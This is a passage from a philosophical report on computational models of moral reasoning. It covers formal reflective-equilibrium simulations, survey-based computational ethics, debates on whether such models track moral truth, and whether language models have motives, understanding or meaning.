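The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, together with their negations. Valid arguments link the sentences, so accepting some commits the agent to others. The agent's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in less obvious ways. Her *theory* is a fully consistent set of sentences from the same list, called principles. The theory's content is everything that follows from it.

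Three measures, each at most 1, evaluate the combination of commitments and theory. Let *n* be the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation once.

- **Account** is 1 − (*d*/*n*)<sup>2</sup>. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to *d*. Each implication of the theory on which the agent has no view adds 0.3.
- **Systematicity** is 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*m*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the number of principles and *m* the number of sentences in the theory's content.
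- **Faithfulness** is 1 − (*g*/*n*)<sup>2</sup>, where *g* is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The total score is a weighted sum:

*Z* = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. The agent first picks the theory with the highest score given her commitments, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

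### One revision with two sets of weights

Suppose the list has four sentences. One is the principle that it is permissible to kill one person whenever that saves five. The other three are the verdicts that the man may flip the switch in Switch, that he may push someone in Footbridge, and that Thomson's surgeon may cut up his visitor for organs. The principle implies all three verdicts. Ann initially accepts the principle and the verdict on Switch but rejects the other two, so her commitments are inconsistent.

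Only two theories are serious candidates. One is the principle by itself, which contradicts two of her commitments. The other is a list of her three verdicts, which contradicts only the principle. The table gives their scores under two sets of weights, listed in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues used the first set in their examples, and the second reorders the same three numbers.

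| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Score with 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score with 0.55, 0.10, 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principle | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| The three verdicts | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

With the first weights, Ann adopts the principle as her theory and then revises her commitments. Accepting both the push and the surgery raises account to 1 and lowers faithfulness to 0.75, for a total of 0.975. Accepting only one would give 0.972, so she accepts both. With the second weights, she adopts the three verdicts and gives up the principle, which raises her score from 0.941 to 0.953. Both runs end there, and in each case no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher.

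The same person, with the same starting judgments, ends up endorsing the surgeon or rejecting the principle, depending on three numerical weights. Beisbart and colleagues leave open which weights are right and mention several possibilities, including that one set is part of the method, that the weights depend on the topic, and that each person may choose her own.

The choice of sentences can matter even more. Ann's second theory is just a list, and most philosophers would look for something better. If the researcher adds a simplified principle of double effect, which implies that the switch is permissible and the push and the surgery are not, Ann adopts it and gives up the original principle under both sets of weights. But the model can't come up with double effect by itself, whereas finding such principles is much of what real moral philosophers do.

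### Where the process stops

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always halts. The agent changes her judgments or principles only when doing so raises the score, so she never returns to an earlier combination. Since there are only finitely many combinations, she must eventually stop.

The agent can halt before reaching the best result, because she never changes her theory and her commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of initial commitments on a network of seven sentences. In 95% of the runs, the agent reached the highest possible score. In 75% of those, or 71% of all runs, she also reached a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all her commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights instead, 88% of runs reached the highest score, and 65% of those, or 57% of all runs, ended in full equilibrium.

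The process can go wrong, as it does with Ann's four sentences. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, she begins with the three verdicts and rejects the principle. But a shorter list is more systematic, so she drops one verdict from her theory and then from her commitments, and later does the same with another. She ends up with a single prohibition, on either the push or the surgery. She still rejects the principle but has no view about the other cases. Her score is 0.944, although adopting the principle would have given her 0.975. The measure of systematicity is partly responsible, since it gives the maximum score to any theory with one principle, however little follows from it.

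Critics of reflective equilibrium worry that people with different initial commitments will reach different end points. Later simulations of the model tested this on 13,000 randomly generated networks, with two random starting points for each. Of the starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium, 77% led to only one. When each of a network's two starting points led to only one full equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only 27% of cases. Still, the process increased agreement. The share of pairs that were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both without contradiction, rose from 7% for initial commitments to 31% for end points.

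A person also cannot use this method to justify just any combination of views. A network of seven sentences has 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments, but in a typical network they led to only about 22 different full equilibria. Yet in all 30 networks examined this way, every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another, so the smaller number of end points does little to help the method settle whether the man may push.

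The random networks may also be a poor guide to real moral views, which have more structure. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran 576,000 set-ups with four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They conclude that they cannot give a general verdict on its performance. How conservative reflective equilibrium is in the model also depends largely on the weight given to faithfulness, which bears on the old complaint that the method is too conservative.

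Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, uses the model to study a question from Rawls's later work, how citizens with different religions and philosophies could agree on what is just. Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which they all accept the same conception of justice and each can justify it from their own outlook. He assumed that each outlook would have to support the conception, not merely be neutral about it. Lohse tests this assumption in simulations and finds some support for it, but regards the result as a benchmark because the model simplifies so much.

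### Agents who judge one case at a time

Beisbart and colleagues' agent surveys all the sentences at once. People usually meet cases one by one, and *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models this. In its simulations, a case is a row of five yes-or-no features. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the maximum number of features by which another case can differ from the central one and still be acceptable.

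| Case | More saved than killed | Redirects an existing threat | No personal force | Victim not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Loop | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Trapdoor | yes | no | yes | no |
| Footbridge | yes | no | no | no |

Suppose Ann and Ben both take Switch as the central case and tolerate one difference. They accept Loop and reject Footbridge. Their rule also forbids the trapdoor case, but both find it acceptable. Ann raises her tolerance to two differences, while Ben makes Loop his central case. They now agree on all four cases in the table. But suppose someone creates a new threat from a distance to save one person, and a bystander dies as a side effect. This case differs from Switch in two features and from Loop in three, so Ann accepts it and Ben doesn't.

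An agent can also suppress the intuition or postpone the case. Every simulated agent eventually reached an equilibrium, but groups of ten agents with different starting rules reached nearly ten different equilibria. Agents with the same starting rule, intuitions and order of cases could still diverge, because each conflict gave them another choice. More intuitions therefore led to more disagreement. The model somewhat exaggerates the disagreement because its agents never reconsider a case they have classified, so an early choice restricts all later ones.

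Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real people agree as often as they do because they influence each other, much as judges follow precedent. *Precedent and Interpersonal Convergence in the Method of Reflective Equilibrium* presents a related model in which agents revise their rules in response to their own intuitions and the precedents that others set. The simulations compared isolated agents, agents in a ring, agents with four neighbours each, and fully connected agents. More connections made the group more likely to settle on one equilibrium but did not guarantee it. *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium* examines a narrower task, in which peers start from identical lists of commitments and look for the rule that captures them.

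Agreement reached by following precedent is weaker evidence for a rule than independent agreement. If ten people reach the same rule independently, that is some evidence that the cases themselves support it, but if nine of them followed the tenth, their agreement adds little to that one person's opinion.

### Running the method on survey answers

All the agents so far are imaginary, and researchers choose or randomly generate their judgments. In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues propose using real people's judgments. Researchers would write moral principles as code or formulas, measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public, and compare the two on a growing set of test cases. Where principles and intuitions conflict, researchers would revise one or the other and test again.

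Awad and colleagues give the example of a program that matches donated kidneys with patients. Suppose it gives priority to patients in better general health, which seems reasonable. Tests on patient data might then show that it disadvantages poor people, who more often have other illnesses. The designers would have to state the concern about poverty as a principle, add it to the program and repeat the tests. Judgments could change as well. Most people don't know how painful dialysis is or how long a patient can live on it, and the researchers expect that telling them might bring their views closer to those of experts.

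This is a proposal for organising research, and nobody could yet run it on a program like Beisbart and colleagues'. That program has to be told which principle implies which verdict, and survey data don't include this information. Mikhail's rules show how much work it takes to derive verdicts on even a few trolley cases. The number of possible positions also grows quickly, from about 2,000 with seven sentences to more than 10<sup>47</sup> with a hundred, so the program would have to search for small improvements instead of comparing every position.

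The program also treats each commitment as equally firm, whereas the surveys show hesitation and disagreement. Beisbart and colleagues say that they could easily add weights for firmness. Disagreement is harder to handle, because a group of consistent people can have inconsistent majority views:

| | Using a person as a means is always wrong | Loop uses the man as a means | Flipping the switch in Loop is wrong |
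|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three people is in equilibrium, but by majority vote the group accepts two premises and rejects what follows from them. A program that repaired this inconsistency would be revising a set of views that none of the three holds. Awad and colleagues suggest that democratic theory and the study of voting rules could help when people disagree, but leave this largely to others.

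The most important missing data are the participants' own revisions. A survey records what people think before anyone shows them the conflicting principle. A program can calculate which judgment Ann should give up under certain weights, but she is in equilibrium only if she gives it up. Researchers would have to show participants the conflict, let them think about it, and ask again some days later. The repeated kidney sessions come closest, but their participants never saw a principle that contradicted their choices.

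### Coherent prejudice

A racist can be in reflective equilibrium, just as he could pass the consistency test from the war study. One objection is therefore that if coherence is enough to justify moral views, it justifies his. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, anyone whose initial commitments are exactly the content of a single principle gets the maximum score of 1 and has no reason to change anything, whether the principle is "everyone's pain counts equally" or "only my own people's pain counts".

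Defenders of reflective equilibrium can answer that a prejudiced person's equilibrium is probably narrow. Prejudices usually come with other beliefs, and a wide equilibrium has to include the evidence about those. Suppose a doctor believes that equal pain deserves equal relief, but gives weaker painkillers to patients from a minority because he thinks they feel less pain. Once he accepts the medical evidence that they feel just as much, his practice contradicts his principle. Beisbart and colleagues' model can represent this because the links between sentences may depend on background theories. In the same way, it could include evidence that an intuition has a suspect cause.

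The background theories help only if they have some independent support. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore requires that they not rest on the same judgments as the principles they are meant to test. If a racist defends his principle with a history of his people's superiority, but believes that history because of the principle, the history adds no support.

This reply doesn't work for a racist who has his facts right and feels no attraction to equality. The best answer is that no other method would change his mind either. Any argument against him needs a moral premise, such as that suffering matters no matter who feels it, and he rejects every such premise. Other people can still conclude from their own equilibrium that he is wrong. But accepting this answer means accepting that a person can reason as well as the method requires and still hold terrible views.

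Few real people are so consistent, which is a reason to keep the hesitant judgments that Rawls would discard and to be cautious about running the method on average survey answers. If most of a population shares a prejudice against a small minority, the minority's judgments barely affect the average, although they are the most likely to unsettle the majority's equilibrium.

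## The objection that a model does not track moral truth

If most people in a survey would give a kidney to the patient who shares their religion, a model fitted to their answers will do the same. The better it fits, the more closely it will reproduce the prejudice. This suggests a general argument against using such models as evidence in ethics:

1. The human answers used to fit a model determine its output.
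2. If those answers were mistaken, the output would be the same.
3. If a method would give the same answer whether or not that answer was correct, its answer is no evidence of what is right.
4. So the model's output is no evidence of what is right.

The argument relies on the idea of truth-tracking. A method tracks the truth if its answers would have differed had the facts differed. A smoke alarm tracks smoke, whereas an alarm clock set for noon doesn't, even if a fire happens to break out at noon.

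The definition of tracking is awkward to apply if, as some philosophers think, basic moral truths could not have been different. We can still ask whether people judge right acts differently from wrong ones, just as we can check whether a calculator gives different answers to problems that have different answers, even though 7 × 8 could not have been anything other than 56.

### "Is" and "ought"

This argument is easy to confuse with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's point that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, apply Hume's point to the Moral Machine website. An engineer could score a car's software by how closely its choices match the website's average answers. LaCroix and Luccioni call this a fallacy because the answers describe what people say they would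 do, and nothing follows from that about what a car ought to do.

Researchers often go from describing moral judgments to having a model issue them, without defending the step. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveys 92 papers on morality in language technology. It lists eleven, including work on Delphi, that present their approach as descriptive or applied ethics but use models that output moral judgments about new situations. Two thirds of the 92 papers never define their moral terms.

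Hume's point is about logical implication, while the truth-tracking argument is about evidence. "Nine in ten people say it is wrong to push the man" does not imply that pushing him is wrong. It makes that conclusion probable if we add the premise that such judgments are usually correct. Hume shows that we would need a premise of this kind even if people never made moral mistakes. He leaves open whether the premise is true, and the truth-tracking argument gives a reason to doubt it.

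### The model as an instrument

A defender of the models can compare them to thermometers. A thermometer has no beliefs about heat, but it is still evidence of the temperature. (Whether a moral judge needs understanding or motives is a separate objection.)

The comparison also shows a gap in the numbered argument. The height of the mercury determines a thermometer's reading, and the reading would be the same even if that height were misleading. The argument would therefore imply that no thermometer is evidence of the temperature. Its mistake is to hold the mercury fixed instead of asking whether the mercury would have stood at a different height had the room been colder. For a moral model, the question is whether people would have answered differently had a different answer been right. If so, a model fitted to their answers would have given a different output too.

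A model can therefore be evidence of people's intuitions, and the intuitions may in turn be evidence of what is right, but either inference can fail. The language models that still rated closing the lift door as wrong after the neighbour was replaced with a mosquito were poor evidence even of intuitions. If a model does measure intuitions well, the objection that it does not track moral truth applies to the intuitions themselves. The comparison with thermometers no longer helps at this point, because we can check a thermometer in melting ice but have no such check for moral intuitions.

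### Street's evolutionary argument

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives a well-known reason to doubt that intuitions track moral truth. Street argues against realism, which she defines as the view that some truths about value do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

Street starts from the empirical premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and have reason to return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left fewer descendants. Chimpanzees, too, seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks selection shaped basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than complete moral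 judgments, and that these tendencies then shaped the judgments. Had humans evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered views about killing children would probably be different.

Realists then have to decide whether this influence had anything to do with the moral truth. If it didn't, Street compares our situation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Street denies that careful reflection can act as a rudder, because we can only test some of our value judgments against others, and selection influenced them all. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, likewise denies that moral reflection escapes evolutionary influence.

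The realist can instead claim that our ancestors had more surviving children because they could recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better: value judgments helped our ancestors because they linked circumstances to useful responses. A reflex that pulls the hand from a hot surface does this, and so does the judgment that one should return a favour. The judgment would have been just as useful if it were false. This hypothesis can explain people's value judgments without assuming any independent moral truths.

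Street adds that her argument does not depend on evolution in particular. Any good causal explanation of our values would do, if it covers enough of them and leaves out moral truth. The models in this report could therefore supply such explanations. In Cushman's account of Footbridge, for example, a child comes to dislike pushing because pushes led to tears and a scolding. The learning rule has a term for the tears but none for whether pushing is wrong. Yet many people would say that causing tears is part of what makes pushing wrong, so an explanation that leaves out wrongness can still include the facts that make an act wrong.

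### Replies to Street

Several realists develop this idea into a third-factor reply. David Enoch assumes that survival is generally good. On that assumption, selection pushed our ancestors towards a moral truth by pushing them towards valuing survival, even though it favoured only reproduction. Survival is the third factor, which explains why our values match the truth. Erik Wielenberg argues similarly about rights. He assumes that creatures with our mental capacities have rights, and points out that a creature needs much the same capacities to believe that it has them.

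The obvious complaint is that Enoch and Wielenberg use moral beliefs to defend moral beliefs. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, imagines a patient whose optometrist's tests suggest colour-blindness. The patient can't answer by looking at the wall and insisting that it is green. Vavova thinks Thomas Nagel makes this mistake in his reply to Street, when he rejects the evolutionary explanation because he is more confident of realism. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* argues that third-factor replies fail for moral realism even on the theory of knowledge most favourable to them. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, instead defends the hypothesis that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths against the three main objections to it.

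Vavova's own reply is more persuasive. An optometrist can diagnose colour-blindness only because she knows the colours of her test cards. Similarly, Street can show that selection led us away from the moral truth only if she has some idea of what that truth is. If morality could be about anything, even throwing ourselves off cliffs, we can't say whether selection pushed us towards or away from it. If Street may assume that morality is about more than having children, a realist may assume that pain is bad. The realist can then argue that selection led us to at least one moral truth.

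This reply answers the charge that evolution gives us evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken. It would not persuade a sceptic who trusts no moral beliefs to start trusting some. But as Vavova points out, that sceptic doesn't need to appeal to evolution, and the same doubts would apply to our beliefs about the physical world.

Particular intuitions are still open to challenge. Someone who already accepts that a stranger's pain is as bad as a brother's has good reason to suspect a model in which a brother counts for as much as 30 strangers, because natural selection would have favoured such partiality whether or not it was justified. If Street's general argument succeeded against realism, it would discredit philosophers' intuitions as much as those of survey participants, so it gives us no reason to trust a philosopher's verdict more than a model's output.

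### When a model beats its teacher

In some fields, a model can be more reliable than the people it copies, though the argument so far has assumed otherwise. A researcher asks an expert to judge many cases, fits a simple equation to the judgments, and finds that the equation predicts outcomes better than the expert did. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. It works because the equation applies the expert's policy without her lapses.

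Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies of this kind. They measured an expert's accuracy *r* as the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes, which can be broken down as follows:

*r* = *G R*<sub>e</sub>*R*<sub>s</sub> + *C* √(1 − *R*<sub>s</sub><sup>2</sup>) √(1 − *R*<sub>e</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Here *R*<sub>e</sub> measures how well the best linear equation predicts the outcomes from the available information, and *R*<sub>s</sub> measures how well a linear equation predicts the expert's judgments. *G* is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. *C* is the correlation between their errors, so it is positive if the expert notices something relevant that a linear equation misses. The accuracy of the model of the expert is *G R*<sub>e</sub>.

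Suppose *G* = 0.8, *R*<sub>e</sub> = 0.7 and *R*<sub>s</sub> = 0.8. The model's accuracy is 0.56. If *C* = 0, the expert's accuracy is 0.45, because her departures from her own policy are only noise. If *C* = 0.3, her accuracy is 0.58 and she beats the model, because some of those departures are insights.

In a talk on this research, Kaufmann (2016) reported that the model did better than the judge in 42 of 52 tasks. For instance, when 98 psychology graduate students forecast other students' first-year grades, the models' correlation with the actual grades was 0.17 higher. But when ten clinicians estimated IQ from patients' responses to inkblots, the models did worse by 0.14 to 0.17.

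Moral judgments are noisy too, and a model that averages out a person's slips can be a better guide to what she thinks than her own last answer. We would need to know the outcomes to find out whether it is also a better guide to what is *right*. A bank can wait to see which firms go bankrupt and then calculate *C*, but nobody can do this for kidney allocation. A participant who departs from her usual weights for one unusual patient may have slipped, or may have seen something the weights leave out. Treating all such departures as noise assumes that *C* is zero.

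We could use the opinion of moral experts in place of an outcome. Some studies in the meta-analysis did something similar. One, for example, compared 13 doctors' ratings of heart failure with a single doctor's judgment. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that bootstrapping helped less with a subjective standard than with an objective one. More importantly, agreement with the experts would show that a judgment is right only if we already had reason to trust the experts.

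### Majorities

Combining many people's answers also removes noise. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority tends to be more reliable than its members if each of them is right more than half the time and they judge independently. With three people who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6<sup>3</sup> = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are is 3 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 65% of the time. The same calculation works for larger groups:

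| Each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

If people tend to be wrong about a question, a larger survey makes the majority more likely to be wrong. We can't tell from the survey whether people tend to be right or wrong, because about 60% of them could agree with each other in either case.

Real people also share influences, so they do not judge independently. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012), Dietrich and Spiekermann say that voters "notoriously" violate Condorcet's assumption of independence. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that independence and competence are in tension. A simple example shows one way this can happen. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on half of all moral questions, but a shared bias makes them right only 40% of the time on the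 other half. Each person is right 60% of the time overall, as in the top row. A majority of eleven is right 99% of the time on the easy questions and 25% on the misleading ones. That is 62% overall, compared with 75% if their judgments were independent. With 101 people, the overall figure falls to 51%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the misleading questions.

When a model is fitted to pooled survey answers, more data make it a better estimate of what the population thinks, including any errors the population shares. Correcting those errors requires something the survey doesn't contain, such as an argument that a particular feature is morally irrelevant.

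### What there is to track

All of this assumes that there is a moral truth. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that a benchmark makes the same assumption, because it scores a system against a set of correct answers. It also assumes that we know those answers. Philosophers disagree about both assumptions, and the truth-tracking objection changes depending on which of them hold.

| View | What it holds | What a model would have to track |
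|---|---|---|
| Realism | Moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes | Facts that everyone's intuitions might miss |
| Constructivism (Street's example) | A person's values, after reflection, determine what she has reason to do | Where her reflection would lead |
| Expressivism | Moral claims express attitudes and do not describe facts | No independent facts; only the attitudes |
| Error theory | All moral claims are false, because there are no objective values | Nothing |

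The objection is most serious if realism is true. Under constructivism, moral truth is constructed from intuitions, so it is no coincidence that they bear on it. A person can still be mistaken. Street gives the example of someone who thinks he may treat members of another group worse but would give up this view in reflective equilibrium. A model fitted to his present answers would repeat his mistake. To avoid this, it would also have to simulate his revisions, which the surveys don't record.

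If expressivism is correct, a model of people's attitudes isn't missing any moral facts, and someone who rejects its output is expressing a different attitude. Many expressivists still call moral claims true or mistaken, but they treat these judgments as part of moral argument. On their view, whether the model is right is an ordinary moral question, which no theory of measurement can answer.

LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that if realism is false, there is no standard to score a system against. That is too quick, since constructivism provides a standard without attitude-independent facts, although a hard one to apply. They also argue that benchmarks would fail even if realism were true, because training data can't cover every rare situation and a rare moral mistake can do great harm. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make measurement impossible. Researchers can know a medical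 test's error rate without having tried it on every rare disease. It is easier to accept LaCroix and Luccioni's proposal that researchers speak of values instead of ethics and state whose values a system reflects.

### Whether moral truths form a system

Even if intuitions usually tracked moral truth, a model would still have to generalize from the cases people have judged to new ones. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, doubts that it can. He begins with a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that truths form a connected web into which lies don't fit. If so, a language model could use the connections to fill gaps in its training data. For example, someone who knows that a three-by-three grid contains exactly one *x*, that it isn't in the top or bottom row, and that it isn't in the right-hand square of the middle row can infer, without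 being told, that it isn't in the right-hand column.

Queloz argues that moral truths may not fit together in this way. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, that they conflict, and that no common unit or general rule settles the conflicts. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one of them is false, so the conflict helps us find an error. But if honesty requires telling a friend the truth and kindness requires sparing his feelings, both requirements may be real. The one we fail to meet still applies, and we feel regret for not meeting it. Removing such conflicts to make a model's data consistent would distort what the model is meant to represent.

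Queloz's wording of these conflicts weakens the argument. He writes that a person ought to do something in light of one value and ought not to in light of another. These statements are consistent, just as a house can be attractive for its price and unattractive for its location. They also extend to new cases, since honesty will count against the next lie too. Kaleido, a model Queloz discusses, works on this principle. Its training data are 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 listed for 31,000 situations that people had submitted to Delphi. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, Kaleido can list honesty and the friend's well-being and estimate whether each supports or opposes the lie. Queloz accepts that such reminders are useful, but objects that a model can't settle which consideration matters more to the person who has to act. His argument is therefore strongest when applied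 to overall verdicts.

Queloz claims only that moral truths are "at least partly asystematic", so they may still be orderly within limited areas. He compares ethics with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's picture of science as a patchwork of separate models, though he thinks science differs because all its models describe one material world. Even a patchwork allows predictions within each patch. Kidney allocation might be one such area, in which case a computational model could extend judgments from some patients to others, though perhaps not to decisions about self-driving cars.

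Human judgments do show this kind of local order. Weighted sums with fixed weights predicted about 90% of individual participants' held-out kidney choices. Queloz can reply that this shows only how people judge, and that moral truth itself may be less orderly. However, he supports his view partly by describing our values as the product of many historical traditions. If moral truth is a product of what people have come to value, evidence about how people value things is relevant to its structure.

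Researchers could test whether people weigh different values on a common scale. Suppose a person treats honesty as twice as important as kindness when only those two conflict, and kindness as three times as important as loyalty. If she uses a common scale, she should treat honesty as six times as important as loyalty in cases she has not yet judged. If such predictions often failed for people who had thought the cases through and stood by their answers, that would support Queloz. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence against him, because a person can apply one scale consistently and still have the wrong one.

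## The objection that a model has no values

Many people think that moral judgment, unlike measuring temperature, requires values. Someone who asks a friend whether to report a colleague relies on the friend to care about the answer, to understand what is at stake and to mean what he says. On this view, a system that cares about nothing, and may not understand its own words, cannot be an authority on what is right, however well its verdicts match other people's.

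The objection combines the claims that the system has no motives, that it does not understand moral concepts, and that its words have no meaning. These claims need separate answers, because a person can understand cruelty without caring about it.

### No motivation

Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least slightly moved to avoid it. If they are right, a system without motives can only produce sentences that look like moral judgments. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes a test for when an AI system has ethics of its own. The system must work out for itself which principles to follow, intend to do what they require, and revise them when they turn out to be inconsistent. Lu thinks current language models fail this test. A military drone that gets better at sparing medics in simulated training fails too, because it has only learned to earn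 more reward points.

Children also learn from rewards and punishments, though, and many grow up to have values of their own, so this kind of training can't by itself rule values out. Lu denies that language models reason morally partly because they produce judgments by predicting the next piece of text. That reason is hard to reconcile with the test, which concerns what a system can do, whatever process it uses. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that people who dismiss language models as "just next-token predictors" need to justify doing so further.

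Even if no model has motives, a model's moral claims can still be true, just as a judge who has stopped caring about justice may still explain accurately why a sentence is unfair. But such a judge has less reason to be careful or honest when nobody is checking, so people would be unwise to take her word for it.

### No understanding

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one of the more likely words, and repeats the process. In an example from Landes's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (2025), a model given "I knocked my pencil off of my" might assign 50% to "desk" and 10% to "table". Landes and several other philosophers call the resulting text bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of a statement made without concern for whether it is true. A critic can make the same objection to a model's use of moral words, since it could learn that "cruel" often appears near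 "torture" without knowing what pain is or why it matters.

The best reply is that people also show their grasp of a concept by using it. Someone who understands "cruel" can apply it to new cases, draw conclusions from it, and withdraw it on learning that the apparent victim was an actor. If grasping a concept means having abilities like these, a model that has them grasps the concept, however it acquired them. Predicting text can require some of them, since the best way to continue "She was wrong to open the letter because" depends on whose letter it was. This account fits moral words better than colour words, because nobody learns "unfair" by looking at a sample.

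But people use moral concepts to guide their actions as well as to draw conclusions. If a system has no motives, it can only draw conclusions, and the evidence that models apply the concepts correctly when they do so is mixed. Delphi's verdict on mowing the lawn at night changed depending on the neighbourhood, but GPT-4o mini classed closing a lift door on a mosquito as wrong. Understanding probably comes in degrees, and a model may have enough to handle familiar cases but not strange ones.

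### No meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make the most radical claim. Their argument has two premises:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a baseball bat, and everyone else sees this and assumes she means a baseball bat. Most people would still call her statement false, so her intention must help determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language, because any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The speaker doesn't have to think about any of this; her concept of the animal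 only has to explain why she used the word.

To support the second premise, they point out that a model converts text into numbered fragments, and that "bat" gets the same numbers whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Models of the same design can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers indicates that they stand for words.

The claim about "bat" is true only of the numbers that enter the network. Later layers adjust those numbers to the surrounding words, so "bat" has different numbers after "cave" than after "cricket". Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that any set of numbers can still be interpreted in many ways. But so can a pattern of activity in Sita's brain, and they need to explain what settles its interpretation in a way that doesn't also apply to the network.

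Other philosophers locate meaning outside the speaker's head. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (in fact Gödel did). When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. The name refers to him when she uses it because she got it from a community that uses it that way, and language models get their words from the same community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy has to intend to use the name as others do. If she gave the name to her pet aardvark, it would no longer refer to the mathematician when she used it.

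They also offer a test in which the people who wrote the training text meant something wildly different by their words, but the statistical patterns in the text stayed the same. The model would have been identical, so they conclude that it is not sensitive to whether its output can be understood. This repeats the mistake of holding the mercury in a thermometer fixed and concluding that the thermometer is not sensitive to temperature. The patterns in people's writing are how meaning could affect a model. If "wrong" had meant "generous", people would have written different sentences with it, and the model would have learned to use it differently.

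Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence, a passer-by can read it as though a competent speaker had written it. They call what the reader supplies "ersatz meaning" and say that it often leads people to true beliefs. But an ant asserts nothing, and if a model asserts nothing either, its output isn't testimony.

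### Which uses need a speaker

A weighted sum fitted to someone's choices about kidney allocation can be evidence about her even if the model has no values. The objection matters most when a person accepts a verdict because the model gave it, as she might trust a friend's judgment.

| Use of a model | If it has no motives | If it has no understanding | If its words have no meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
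| An equation that predicts people's choices | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| A language model that predicts survey answers | no effect | predictions may fail on unusual cases | no effect, as researchers can score the answers |
| A source of arguments that the reader checks | little effect | more bad arguments to reject | the reader supplies the meaning |
| A verdict taken on trust | no reason to expect honesty or care | no reason to expect sound answers to new questions | no assertion to trust |

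Users could also trust a model for its record, as they trust a calculator, but moral questions have no agreed answers to check it against. A model's authority could instead come from a human expert. An early program called MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist, who rated how each possible response to a case bore on four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and then chose the response she considered right. The program searched for a rule that explained all her choices. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed and could only approximate what that one ethicist would advise. Its users therefore still needed a reason to trust her.

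### Checking the reasons

Landes accepts a very cynical view of language models and still thinks people can learn about morality from them. He imagines a bored visitor to an art museum who wants to sound clever and says that the village in Monet's *Haystacks* shows both stasis and change. His companion studies the painting and sees that this is true. When he admits that he made it up, she has no reason to change her mind, because she is no longer relying on his word. The case is different if a friend makes up how long he slept last night, because nobody can check that by looking.

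The difference is whether the matter is within a person's "epistemic reach", Landes's term for what she could find out for herself with enough effort. He thinks many moral questions are. If a chatbot produces an argument against eating meat, the reader can examine its premises and check whether the conclusion follows. It doesn't matter whether the chatbot cared or understood, or even whether it asserted anything.

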